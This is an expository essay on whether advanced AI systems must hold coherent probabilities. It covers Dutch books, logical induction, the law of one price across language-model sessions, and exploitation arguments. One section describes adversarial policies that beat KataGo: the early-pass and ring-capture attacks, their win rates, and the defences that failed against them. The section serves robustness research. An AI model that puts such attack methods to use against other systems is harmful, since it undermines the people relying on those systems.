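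A system could fit this prediction and still be vulnerable to many Dutch books. A bettor can ask for probabilities on a list of claims and then work out the most profitable bets, without having to predict anything. The system could make the same calculation before answering, but only if it knew the whole list. Another AI system might also foresee violations that no human could. Yudkowsky doesn't say how big a violation must be to count as "large".

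He also describes several ways the argument could fail:

- A training process might be powerful enough to produce a very capable system but overlook one particular kind of incoherence. The system itself would also have to tolerate it.
- Some incoherence might be harmless, and so not worth even a tiny amount of computation to remove. But in that case nobody could use it to make the system worse off.
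- Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, while preventing it from modifying itself or building successors.
- There might be some unknown alternative to probability theory that works better and counts as incoherent by the usual standard.
- A system with no visible violations might still not behave like a coherent one, although Yudkowsky knows of no relevant case.

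Because so many designs are possible, he expects at least some highly optimised systems to depart systematically from coherence. He advises against relying on coherence for safety without a fallback.

Training could leave a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose developers reward a forecasting model for accuracy on one question at a time and never compare its answer on A with its answer on not-A. The reward still favours coherence indirectly, but this effect can be tiny compared with the reward for knowing more about A. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, lowers the total squared error by only 0.005. If A is true, learning enough about it to answer 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the error by 0.39.

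### Three sources of pressure

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change real systems. An agent may have reasons to make itself more coherent. The processes that create it, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour coherence. Coherent agents may also have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

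Self-reform is the most demanding of these. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, written mainly by Grace) lists four conditions for it. The agent must detect the fault, face a realistic loss large enough to make the fault a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to change. The third condition can fail because an agent that approved of every trade in a losing series might conclude that losing the money was good. Detecting the fault is trivial for credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, but much harder when the conflict involves hundreds of claims. A language model with fixed weights can correct an answer during a conversation without changing whatever produced the mistake.

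The makers of such a model may still have reason to change it, even if the model places no value on money. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and whose AI system then buys one for 15 dollars because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be coherent by its own standards, but together it and its owner have wasted money. An insurer that uses a model's probabilities to set premiums has a similar reason to remove conflicts between those probabilities. Competition would probably correct inconsistencies fastest in systems that post prices in a market, where a rival can profit directly from an inconsistent pair of prices.

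Grace doesn't know how strong any of these pressures is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the pressure on them cannot have been overwhelming. But well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. The strength of the pressure also depends on how hard it is to reform a particular system. According to AI Impacts, the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

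### Is full immunity worth the cost?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the more ambitious argument that advanced systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility because they would otherwise be exploitable. He assumes that the systems have credences and focuses on their preferences, so some of his objections don't apply to an argument about probabilities.

One of Bales's objections, that exploitation arguments don't cover all the axioms of expected utility theory, doesn't apply to the probability axioms, because every violation of those allows a Dutch book. Among the expected utility axioms, he finds no exploitation argument for continuity, which rules out, for example, refusing every gamble that carries any risk of a very bad outcome, however small the risk. He also mentions Elliott Thornley's argument that nothing forces AI systems to satisfy completeness,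 the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, though Bales suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness does work.

Bales also objects that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we are free to choose what the system values. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may simply have wanted each one at a different time. This is less of a problem when a system states its probabilities, since 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A are inconsistent whatever the system wants. But the problem returns if we try to infer credences from behaviour alone. Bales notes that we would then also need to constrain the probabilities, perhaps by assuming that the system is fairly well calibrated.

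Bales's most important objection here is that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation might outweigh its benefits. Exploitable preferences do no harm if nobody exploits them. A would-be exploiter has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. To exploit preferences about a rare mineral, for instance, someone needs access to the mineral. Incoherent credences are similar, except that a system that answers questions gives its probabilities to anyone who asks, so the harder part is getting it to trade at them. Bales accepts that events can also cause losses without an exploiter, as in the farm example, but thinks this justifies protection only against conflicts that are likely to arise naturally.

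An opponent who cannot make a Dutch book against a coherent system can still exploit it in other ways. Fraudsters exploit people by giving them false information, and investors make money from people who understand the stock market less well than they do. Both methods work on people with perfectly consistent preferences, and just as well on people with coherent credences.

Bales then turns to the disadvantages of removing inconsistencies. Developers could instead use that effort to improve the system in other ways, such as making it better at reasoning about financial markets. This applies equally to probabilities, as does the need for computation to check for consistency. Another disadvantage arises when an AI system designs its successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to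 exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

That last problem is much less serious for probabilities. A system with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A need not value either number for its own sake. If it values accuracy, measured by squared error, it should prefer a successor with credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which are more accurate whether or not A is true.

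Bales also points to successful institutions that remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite strong commercial competition. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. The board's preferences would then form a cycle even though no member's do. A democracy's preferences can also form a cycle over time as one government replaces another. Bales suggests that exploitability either does these institutions little harm or brings benefits that make up for the harm.

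Groups can combine probabilities badly too. Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z is true, and a board has three members, each of whom assigns credence 0.8 to a different claim and 0.1 to the other two. If the board adopts the median credence for each claim, it will price all three at 0.1, and a bettor can buy the three tickets for 0.30 and collect 1. The board could prevent this by using the average instead, which is one third for each claim. Majority voting has survived even though it can produce cycles, but cycles have no fix this simple, so its survival is weaker evidence that incoherent probabilities would survive.

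More intelligent systems might even find coherence harder. Bales cites observations that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. This may be because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict. The same reasoning applies to probabilities, since pricing more claims can raise a bettor's guaranteed profit but never lower it. Bales regards these considerations, like his examples of boards and democracies, as suggestive rather than decisive.

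He concludes that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He defends the weaker claim that optimisation will push advanced systems towards behaving like unexploitable ones, especially in situations they are likely to encounter, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. If this is right, a system's probabilities should be most consistent with one another on questions it often answers or trades on, and an evaluator should look for the remaining conflicts in unusual questions. Unlike Yudkowsky's prediction, this one allows for large violations that humans can predict.

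### A test from the game of Go

Superhuman Go programs are a test of whether great skill removes exploitable weaknesses. The weaknesses are bad moves rather than incoherent credences, but Go should be a favourable case for the optimisation argument. Because each player wins only if the other loses, training to win should expose weaknesses that an opponent could use.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. With 4,096 "visits" (the unit of search) per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not the network's weights.

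Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the version with this rule, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it.

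The new adversary won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows positions in which KataGo misses the correct move even after a billion visits. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned its method from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

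KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning. In these games, this estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game and often did not drop until one move before the capture. A bettor who knew about the attack could have bought tickets on the adversary for less than 0.01 each and won on almost all of them. This is not a Dutch book, because KataGo sometimes won, but it shows how much a bettor with better information can gain without finding any incoherence.

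KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. After more training against the improved program, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture was the weakness. They found new attacks that succeeded against all of these defences. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research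 organisation FAR.AI, in which an attack won 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
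| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack by the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and additional search often helped. Any fixed attack was easy to stop, but new variations kept working, even though humans could easily see how to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against equally strong copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose the weakness. This would be an example of Yudkowsky's first loophole, in which training produces great ability but leaves a particular fault uncorrected.

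The results also give some reason to doubt his claim about what humans can predict. Once the ring attack was public, people could describe the weakness in advance, and later versions still had it. But his argument is about general optimisation, and KataGo's training is narrow. KataGo cannot read about the attack, notice that it keeps losing in the same way or redesign its own training. Of Grace's three routes, it therefore relies mainly on the efforts of its makers. The Go results are strong evidence against inferring robustness from skill alone, but weaker evidence against his argument when it is applied to systems that can study and correct their own mistakes.

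Evidence from other kinds of systems is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that unexploitable strategies for the fighting game Street Fighter are still hard to produce with current methods for training competitive agents. But *GPT-Red* (2026) found that language models trained against an attacker that was also learning became steadily more resistant to attacks, as measured by tests kept separate from training.

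Developers can test probabilities for exploitability more conclusively than they can test Go programs. Tseng and colleagues could test whether a defended Go program was still vulnerable only by training new attackers, and a failed attack would not have proved the program safe. But for a fixed list of claims whose logical relations are known, linear programming finds the most profitable Dutch book or proves that none exists.

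## Can any computer meet the requirement in full?

Linear programming can determine whether a list of probabilities allows a Dutch book, but only once someone knows which combinations of true and false claims are possible. These combinations are obvious when the claims are about ranges of a stock return. In mathematics, software and long chains of reasoning, finding them is most of the work. A system can therefore face a sure loss because it hasn't finished working out which combinations are possible.

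### Certainty about every logical truth

If one claim implies another, coherence requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic imply either this claim or its negation, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of whichever is true as of 1 + 1 = 2. This rules out a credence of 0.1, even though that seems sensible for anyone who has not calculated the digit. Coherence requires the same certainty about every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

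The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, shows how demanding this requirement is. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues described it as a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence" behind it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Full coherence would have required a credence of 1 in the hypothesis throughout the 167 years before the proof.

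In such cases, the reasoner needs to do more computation. You have to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but if you know a program's code and input, you can work out its output. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations but not how to learn by thinking, because it assumes the reasoner has already drawn every logical conclusion.

No program can meet the full requirement once the claims can describe computer programs. Suppose a pricing program always returns a price. Someone can write a second program that runs the first to get its price on the claim "the second program outputs 1". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) The second program outputs 0 if the price is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A bettor can run the second program to learn its output. If it outputs 0, the claim is false and the bettor sells a ticket on it; if it outputs 1, the claim is true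 and the bettor buys one. Either way, the bettor gains at least 0.5 per ticket. A better pricing program doesn't help, because someone can write a new second program that runs the better one.

The bettor in this argument has no more knowledge of the world than the system does. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the philosopher Ellery Eells made the same complaint about de Finetti's standard in 1990, namely that a bettor needs only one logical fact the other party has missed to make a Dutch book. Strong optimisation might remove many such gaps from an advanced system, but it cannot remove all of them.

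### Checking a finite list

The impossibility argument does not apply if the requirement covers only a finite list of claims, each built from basic yes-or-no facts using "and", "or" and "not". A program could in principle go through every combination of the facts. But the linear program for the guaranteed profit needs a constraint for every possible combination. Thirty facts have over a billion combinations, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

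There may be no fast way to decide whether such a list is coherent. "Fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites results from 1988 and 1991 showing that the problem is NP-complete. It is quick to confirm that a list is coherent given a set of outcomes with weights that reproduce the stated probabilities, and for n claims at most n + 1 outcomes are needed. But the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm, so a fast way of solving it would provide a fast way of solving all of them.

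The difficulty is easiest to see when a system gives every claim on the list probability 1. Its answers are then coherent only if all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete.

NP-completeness does not prove that the check must be slow. Whether fast methods exist for these problems is the "P versus NP" question, which was still open in late November 2026. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* reports that most computer scientists expect that no such methods exist. But Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reports that Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the possibility that they do exist now deserves more weight. He thinks so because an AI system has proposed a method for 3-SAT, a well-known form of satisfiability, that would be faster than a widely used hypothesis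 from 1999 allows. The proof-checking program Lean had checked the result, but experts were still reviewing it when Twyman wrote. Even with this method, the work would grow enormously with the size of the problem. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and lists of claims with simple relations can be easy to check.

The same difficulty limits bettors. To know that a set of bets is certain to win, a bettor has to rule out every outcome in which the set loses, which can be as hard as checking the prices. So a system that cannot verify its own coherence may still be safe in practice from bettors who have no more computing power than it does.

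### Prices that change as a system thinks

A more realistic standard would have to allow cases like Yudkowsky's lemma example on Arbital. A system gives theorem A a probability of 0.3, then thinks of a lemma B that suggests a proof and gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5. Yudkowsky does not regard this as a full conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating "A and B" as more probable than A. If the system considered the two claims together, thinking of the lemma would raise its credence in both. But someone watching its answers could still point out that they changed incoherently without any new outside evidence.

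Both answers were wrong by the standard of logical omniscience, since a theorem and its lemma each have probability 1. But a rule against such changes would forbid the system to learn by thinking. A usable standard has to let prices change as reasoning proceeds and penalise only errors that someone could have found and exploited with reasonable effort. Logical induction is a detailed attempt to define such a standard.

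### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine a reasoner that posts a price for every sentence of a formal language and can revise its prices each day. A ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A slow "deductive process" supplies proved facts. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give sentences good prices before the process proves or refutes them.

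Each day, every bettor, called a trader, submits a rule for how many tickets to buy or sell, depending on that day's prices and all earlier ones. The trader must produce this rule in polynomial time, which means taking at most some fixed power of n steps on day n. The rule must also be continuous, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's tickets before all the proofs are available by considering every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the facts proved so far. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses, across all plausible worlds and over all time, are limited but its possible gains are not. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy this criterion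 is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than 5 at risk. From then on its total profit grows by 0.50 a day without limit, so the trader exploits the prices.

A trader can exploit prices even on tickets that never pay out. Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so a ticket on one of them would never be settled. Suppose X and Y are two such sentences but "X or Y" is provable. A trader buys ten tickets on X at 0.20 and ten on Y at 0.30, spending 5. Once "X or Y" is proved, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same.

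This criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it applies only to traders with limited computing power and lets each of them win a finite amount. It is stricter in another way, because it rules out even strategies that aren't certain to win, if their possible losses are bounded and their possible gains are not. For example, a trader can buy one ticket when the price falls below 0.50, another when it falls below 0.25, and so on, never spending more than 1 in total. If the price of an undecidable sentence fell towards 0, this trader could accumulate any number of tickets that might each be worth 1. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence therefore has to settle above 0 and, by a similar argument, below 1.

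Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. It takes one more trader into account each day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
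3. It combines all the copies into a single pool. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight $2^{-(k+b)}$, so the whole pool can never lose more than 2. If any one trader could exploit the prices, the pool could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets.
4. It chooses prices at which the pool can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. These gains add up to less than 1 over all time, so the pool does not exploit the prices, and therefore neither does any trader.

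The fourth step requires each order to vary continuously with the prices. Suppose that at price p for claim A, one trader in the pool orders 0.7 − p tickets and another orders 0.5 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The pool's net order is 1.2 − 2p, which is zero at a price of 0.6. With many claims and complicated rules, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices leaves the pool with no profitable trade. At those prices, the pool buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

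Continuity also deals with claims designed to defeat the reasoner. Consider the claim "today's price for this claim is below 0.5", which works like the second program in the impossibility argument. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 0.5 and sold otherwise would profit at any price. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret a continuous trader as one that can see prices only to a limited precision. Their result does not contradict the impossibility argument, because it excludes bettors who could exploit such claims.

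### Long-run guarantees and finite records

If a system meets this criterion, each of its prices eventually settles, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The settled prices are fully coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

More usefully, a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program, which takes longer and longer as n grows. A logical inductor eventually learns to assign a high probability, by day n at the latest, to the claim that output n will be 0, 1 or 2. It also learns to assign the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it cannot tell which is correct. And it learns to assign a probability of about 0.1 to "this digit is a 7"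 for remote digits of π that no available method can predict, an answer that logical omniscience ruled out.

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, or for the first million days, without violating the criterion. An evaluator with only a finite record of answers therefore cannot tell whether a system satisfies the criterion.

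There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any threshold below 1, a day after which the price would stay above that threshold. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then determine whether any given sentence has a proof by checking the deadlines while searching for a proof. No program can do this for a theory that describes computer programs.

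The algorithm caps what each trader can win, but the cap is far too high to be useful. By the bounds in steps 3 and 4, trader number k, starting on day k and risking at most b, can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. For the tenth trader with a budget of 1, that is 6,144. The cap doubles with each later place on the list, and a realistic trading program's place could be a number with thousands of digits.

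Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It resists traders by simulating them and searching for prices by brute force, so it needs far more computation than the traders it simulates. It also cannot focus on a question that matters for a decision. They suggest that a version with simpler traders and approximate prices might work in a limited field, but this was untested in 2016. Using linear-time traders, for instance, would make the algorithm faster but less able to recognise patterns.

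### From prices to choices

An agent that chooses actions usually learns only the result of the option it took, so its mistakes can go uncorrected. If it wrongly believes that a bridge will collapse, it may never cross and never find out that the bridge would have held. A reasoner that only prices sentences doesn't have this problem, because proofs arrive whatever it does.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of decision problems. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives it. In place of traders, they use efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which can recommend an option and promise a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis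 keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and can dismiss it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises. An agent with a mistaken fear of bridges would therefore have to try crossing them when some hypothesis promised a high enough reward for doing so.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such agents learn to value lotteries at their expected reward, even when the outcome depends on digits of π too remote to calculate. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent's choices. But its conditions again concern the long run, so an agent can make any finite number of bad decisions and still meet them.

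### Bettors who combine only a few claims

Dragonevskiy proposes a standard, divided into levels, that an evaluator can test on a finite list of answers. At level k, a bettor can bet on at most k claims at once, and an agreed rule of inference has to connect them. At level 2, the bettor can exploit a conflict between a claim and its negation. At level 3, the bettor can also exploit conflicting prices for A, B and "A and B", or for three comparisons such as "X is taller than Y", "Y is taller than Z" and "X is taller than Z". Dragonevskiy uses the level, together with a bound on the guaranteed profit, to define how well a language model "understands" a set of words. The levels are useful even to someone who rejects that definition.

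For any fixed level, an evaluator can check the prices in polynomial time by solving a small linear program for each permitted set of claims, but the computation required still rises steeply. A list of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. The rules of inference reduce these numbers, because most sets of claims have no relevant connection, but an evaluator who relies on them can miss a conflict that depends on a rule nobody listed.

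Passing at one level does not guarantee passing at the next. Suppose a company has two vacancies and three finalists, and a system gives each finalist a 0.9 chance of being hired. A bettor who looks at only two finalists has no sure gain, because a 0.9 chance that both are hired and a 0.1 chance that neither is would give each a 0.9 chance. But a bettor who sells the system a ticket on each of the three collects 2.70 and pays out at most 2, for a sure gain of 0.70 on a gross stake of 3, or about 0.23 per unit. A level-3 bettor on Dragonevskiy's ladder could place these bets if the agreed rules included "if two of the finalists are hired, the third is not".

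The same thing can happen at higher levels. If ten finalists compete for nine vacancies and a ticket paying 1 on each finalist's success is priced at 0.95, a bettor who combines nine or fewer claims has no sure gain. A bettor who sells all ten tickets collects 9.50 and pays out at most 9, for a sure gain of at least 0.50, or 0.05 per unit of gross stake.

Removing the conflicts at one level is still worthwhile. Dragonevskiy extends the accuracy theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that moving to the nearest prices that pass at a given level reduces the total squared error in every outcome. For the three finalists, the nearest coherent price is two thirds each. If the company fills both vacancies, moving to that price lowers the total squared error from 0.83 to 0.67.

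The size of the permitted profit also matters, because small errors can accumulate along a chain of reasoning. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each combining the previous conclusion with one new premise, and the system prices the starting claim and all ten premises at 0.99. Coherence then requires a price of at least 0.89 for the final conclusion, since the probability that at least one of the eleven claims is false can be at most 0.11. But if an evaluator tolerates a guaranteed profit of 0.01 per unit of gross stake, each new conclusion can be priced 0.03 too low, because each step involves three tickets. After ten steps, the price can have fallen to 0.59.

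A bettor who examines one step at a time never gains more than the permitted 0.01. A bettor who can follow the whole argument can buy a ticket on the final conclusion and sell one on each of the eleven original claims. This bettor collects 10.89, spends 0.59 and owes at most 10 after the bets are settled, for a sure gain of at least 0.30, or 0.025 per unit of gross stake. Whether the same prices meet the requirement therefore depends on how many claims the bettor can combine.

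No program can meet a requirement that no bettor could ever profit. If the requirement applies only in the long run, every finite record of answers is consistent with it. A usable requirement therefore has to specify a class of bettors and a tolerance. For example, it could be that no bettor who combines up to three claims from a given list, using given rules of inference, can be sure of gaining more than 0.01 per unit of gross stake. The bettors in this class should be at least as capable as those the system is likely to meet, since a bettor with more computing power can search for conflicts that the evaluator never checked.

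## Must beliefs also agree across time, sessions and copies?

The Dutch books described so far use prices that are all available at once. But a bettor can also buy a ticket today and sell it back tomorrow, or buy it in one conversation with a language model and sell it in another. A system that learns has to change its prices, so it is hard to find a rule that forbids only the price differences that reveal a fault.

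### Plans to change one's mind

The philosopher David Lewis devised the best-known Dutch book spread over time, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. It works against a system that plans to depart from conditionalisation, the rule that a system that learns E should change its credence in H to its old credence in H given E.

Suppose a system gives E a probability of 0.5 and H given E a probability of 0.8, but plans to hold H at only 0.6 if it learns E. The bettor trades as follows:

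1. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the bettor sells the system a ticket on H given E for 0.80. If E is false, the bettor refunds the price.
2. At the same time, the bettor sells the system a side bet for 0.10 that pays 0.20 if E is true.
3. If E turns out to be true, the bettor buys back the ticket on H for 0.60.

If E is false, the system gets its 0.80 back but loses the 0.10 it paid for the side bet. If E is true, it gains 0.10 on the side bet but loses 0.20 by selling for 0.60 a ticket that cost 0.80. It loses 0.10 either way, and whether H is true doesn't matter because the system no longer holds the ticket. In general, the loss is the gap between the two prices for H multiplied by the probability of E, here (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses the same three trades with slightly different numbers. If the system planned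 to raise its price for H above 0.8 instead, the bettor would reverse every trade. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that systems that conditionalise avoid such Dutch books.

Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the bettor has to know the system's plan. Suppose the system might end up at either 0.60 or 0.95 after learning E. A bettor who has sold the conditional ticket for 0.80 profits if the price falls to 0.60, but can't buy the ticket back at a profit if it rises to 0.95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis's argument shows at most that a system should not plan to depart from conditionalisation, not that it needs a plan or must follow one. The objection protects a language model with fixed weights less than it protects a person, because a bettor can often discover the model's "plan" by opening another session, supplying the evidence and asking for a price.

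J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that even conditionalising can lead to a sure loss if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a system thinks three cases equally likely: only alarm X has gone off, only alarm Y has, or both have. Its credence in "both" is therefore one third. It will then receive a report naming one alarm that has gone off. If the report names X, conditionalising on "X has gone off" rules out "only Y" and raises the credence in "both" to one half. A report naming Y has the same effect. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket on "both" from the system for about 0.33 and sell it back for 0.50, whichever report arrives. The system can avoid the loss by conditionalising on the fact that the report named X rather than Y. If the report is equally likely to name either alarm when both have gone off, the credence in "both" then stays at one third.

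### Learning, forgetting and reflection

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, questioned whether Dutch books spread over time reveal irrationality. If one person prices a claim at 0.5 and another prices it at 0.9, a bettor can buy from the first, sell to the second and keep 0.40. Nobody concludes from this that either person is irrational, and Christensen saw no reason to judge one person more harshly for holding those two prices at different times.

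In *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, the philosopher Darren Bradley (2024) replies that people who learn or forget are not really exploitable. In his example, someone has a credence of 0.5 on Sunday that Monday will be cloudy, and pays 5 pounds for a ticket worth 10 if it is not. On Monday they see the sky, their credence rises to 0.9, and they pay 9 pounds for a ticket worth 11 if it is cloudy. Overall, they lose 3 pounds if it is cloudy and 4 if it isn't. The Monday purchase is still sensible, because it reduces their expected loss from 4 pounds to 3.10. The Sunday purchase was the mistake, but they could not have known that at the time.

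Bradley therefore counts only an "explicit" Dutch strategy as a clear sign of irrationality. In an explicit strategy, each time the person bets, they know the terms of all the bets and know that together the bets guarantee a loss. If the person in his example had known on Sunday that they would consider 0.9 a fair price on Monday, they would have raised their credence immediately and refused the Sunday ticket. A bettor who knew no more than they did could not have known which way to bet on Sunday. The same reasoning applies to people who forget, because someone who learns that they used to be more confident, but has forgotten why, should move back towards their old credence.

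On this view, a person is coherent over time if their earlier and later selves agree about which is better informed, and the worse informed one defers to the other. This suits AI systems well. When a developer retrains a model on more recent data, the new version should not have to match the old version's prices, because a bettor who bought from one and sold to the other would profit from the old version's outdated data.

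Van Fraassen's reflection principle requires deference to one's future self in particular. If $P(A)$ is a system's credence in A now and $P_t(A)$ is its credence at a later time $t$, the principle requires

$$P(A \mid P_t(A) = r) = r$$

Anyone who violates reflection is open to a Dutch book much like Lewis's, but some violations are clearly sensible. William Talbott described a person who is nearly certain, correctly, that they had spaghetti last night. They know that a year from now they will have forgotten, and will put the probability at 0.1 because they eat spaghetti about one day in ten. This is no reason to doubt now what they ate. In Christensen's example, a person is about to be affected by a drug that will make them believe in an hour that they can fly. Similarly, a model that expects a user to talk it into a falsehood later in a conversation should not start believing the falsehood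 now. Simon Huttegger accepts that violating reflection falls short of an ideal of consistency, but argues that it can be the most rational choice in bad circumstances.

### The law of one price

A single language model can answer thousands of users in separate sessions that share no memory. It may price the same claim differently in two sessions even though it has learned and forgotten nothing between them. The law of one price, as Dragonevskiy applies it to models, rules this out because it requires a claim to have the same price in every wording, language and answer format.

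Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.3 in one session, but 0.3 and 0.7 in a second. A bettor confined to either session can't be sure of a profit. A bettor with access to both can buy a ticket that pays 1 if A is true for 0.30 in the second session and sell an identical ticket for 0.70 in the first. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.40 on a gross stake of 2, or 0.20 per unit. This matches the geometric description of the guaranteed profit, because the nearest coherent answer is 0.5 in both sessions, which is 0.2 away from each stated price. Using 0.5 in both sessions would also lower the total squared error of the two prices for A from 0.58 to 0.50, whether or not A is true.

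The law cannot apply to every pair of sessions. If one user uploads a weather forecast and another doesn't, the model should give them different probabilities of rain. Dragonevskiy therefore applies the law only to ways of asking that the deployer (the organisation putting the model into service) has declared equivalent in meaning. Deployers have to choose these carefully, because wording is sometimes evidence. A user who writes "colour" is less likely to be American than one who writes "color", so a model should take the spelling into account when guessing where the user lives, but not when giving the boiling point of a metal.

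### How accurate text prediction breaks the law

Developers first train language models to predict text. The usual training objective, negative log-likelihood, penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the word that came next. Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor violates the law of one price if writing style correlates with opinion in the training text.

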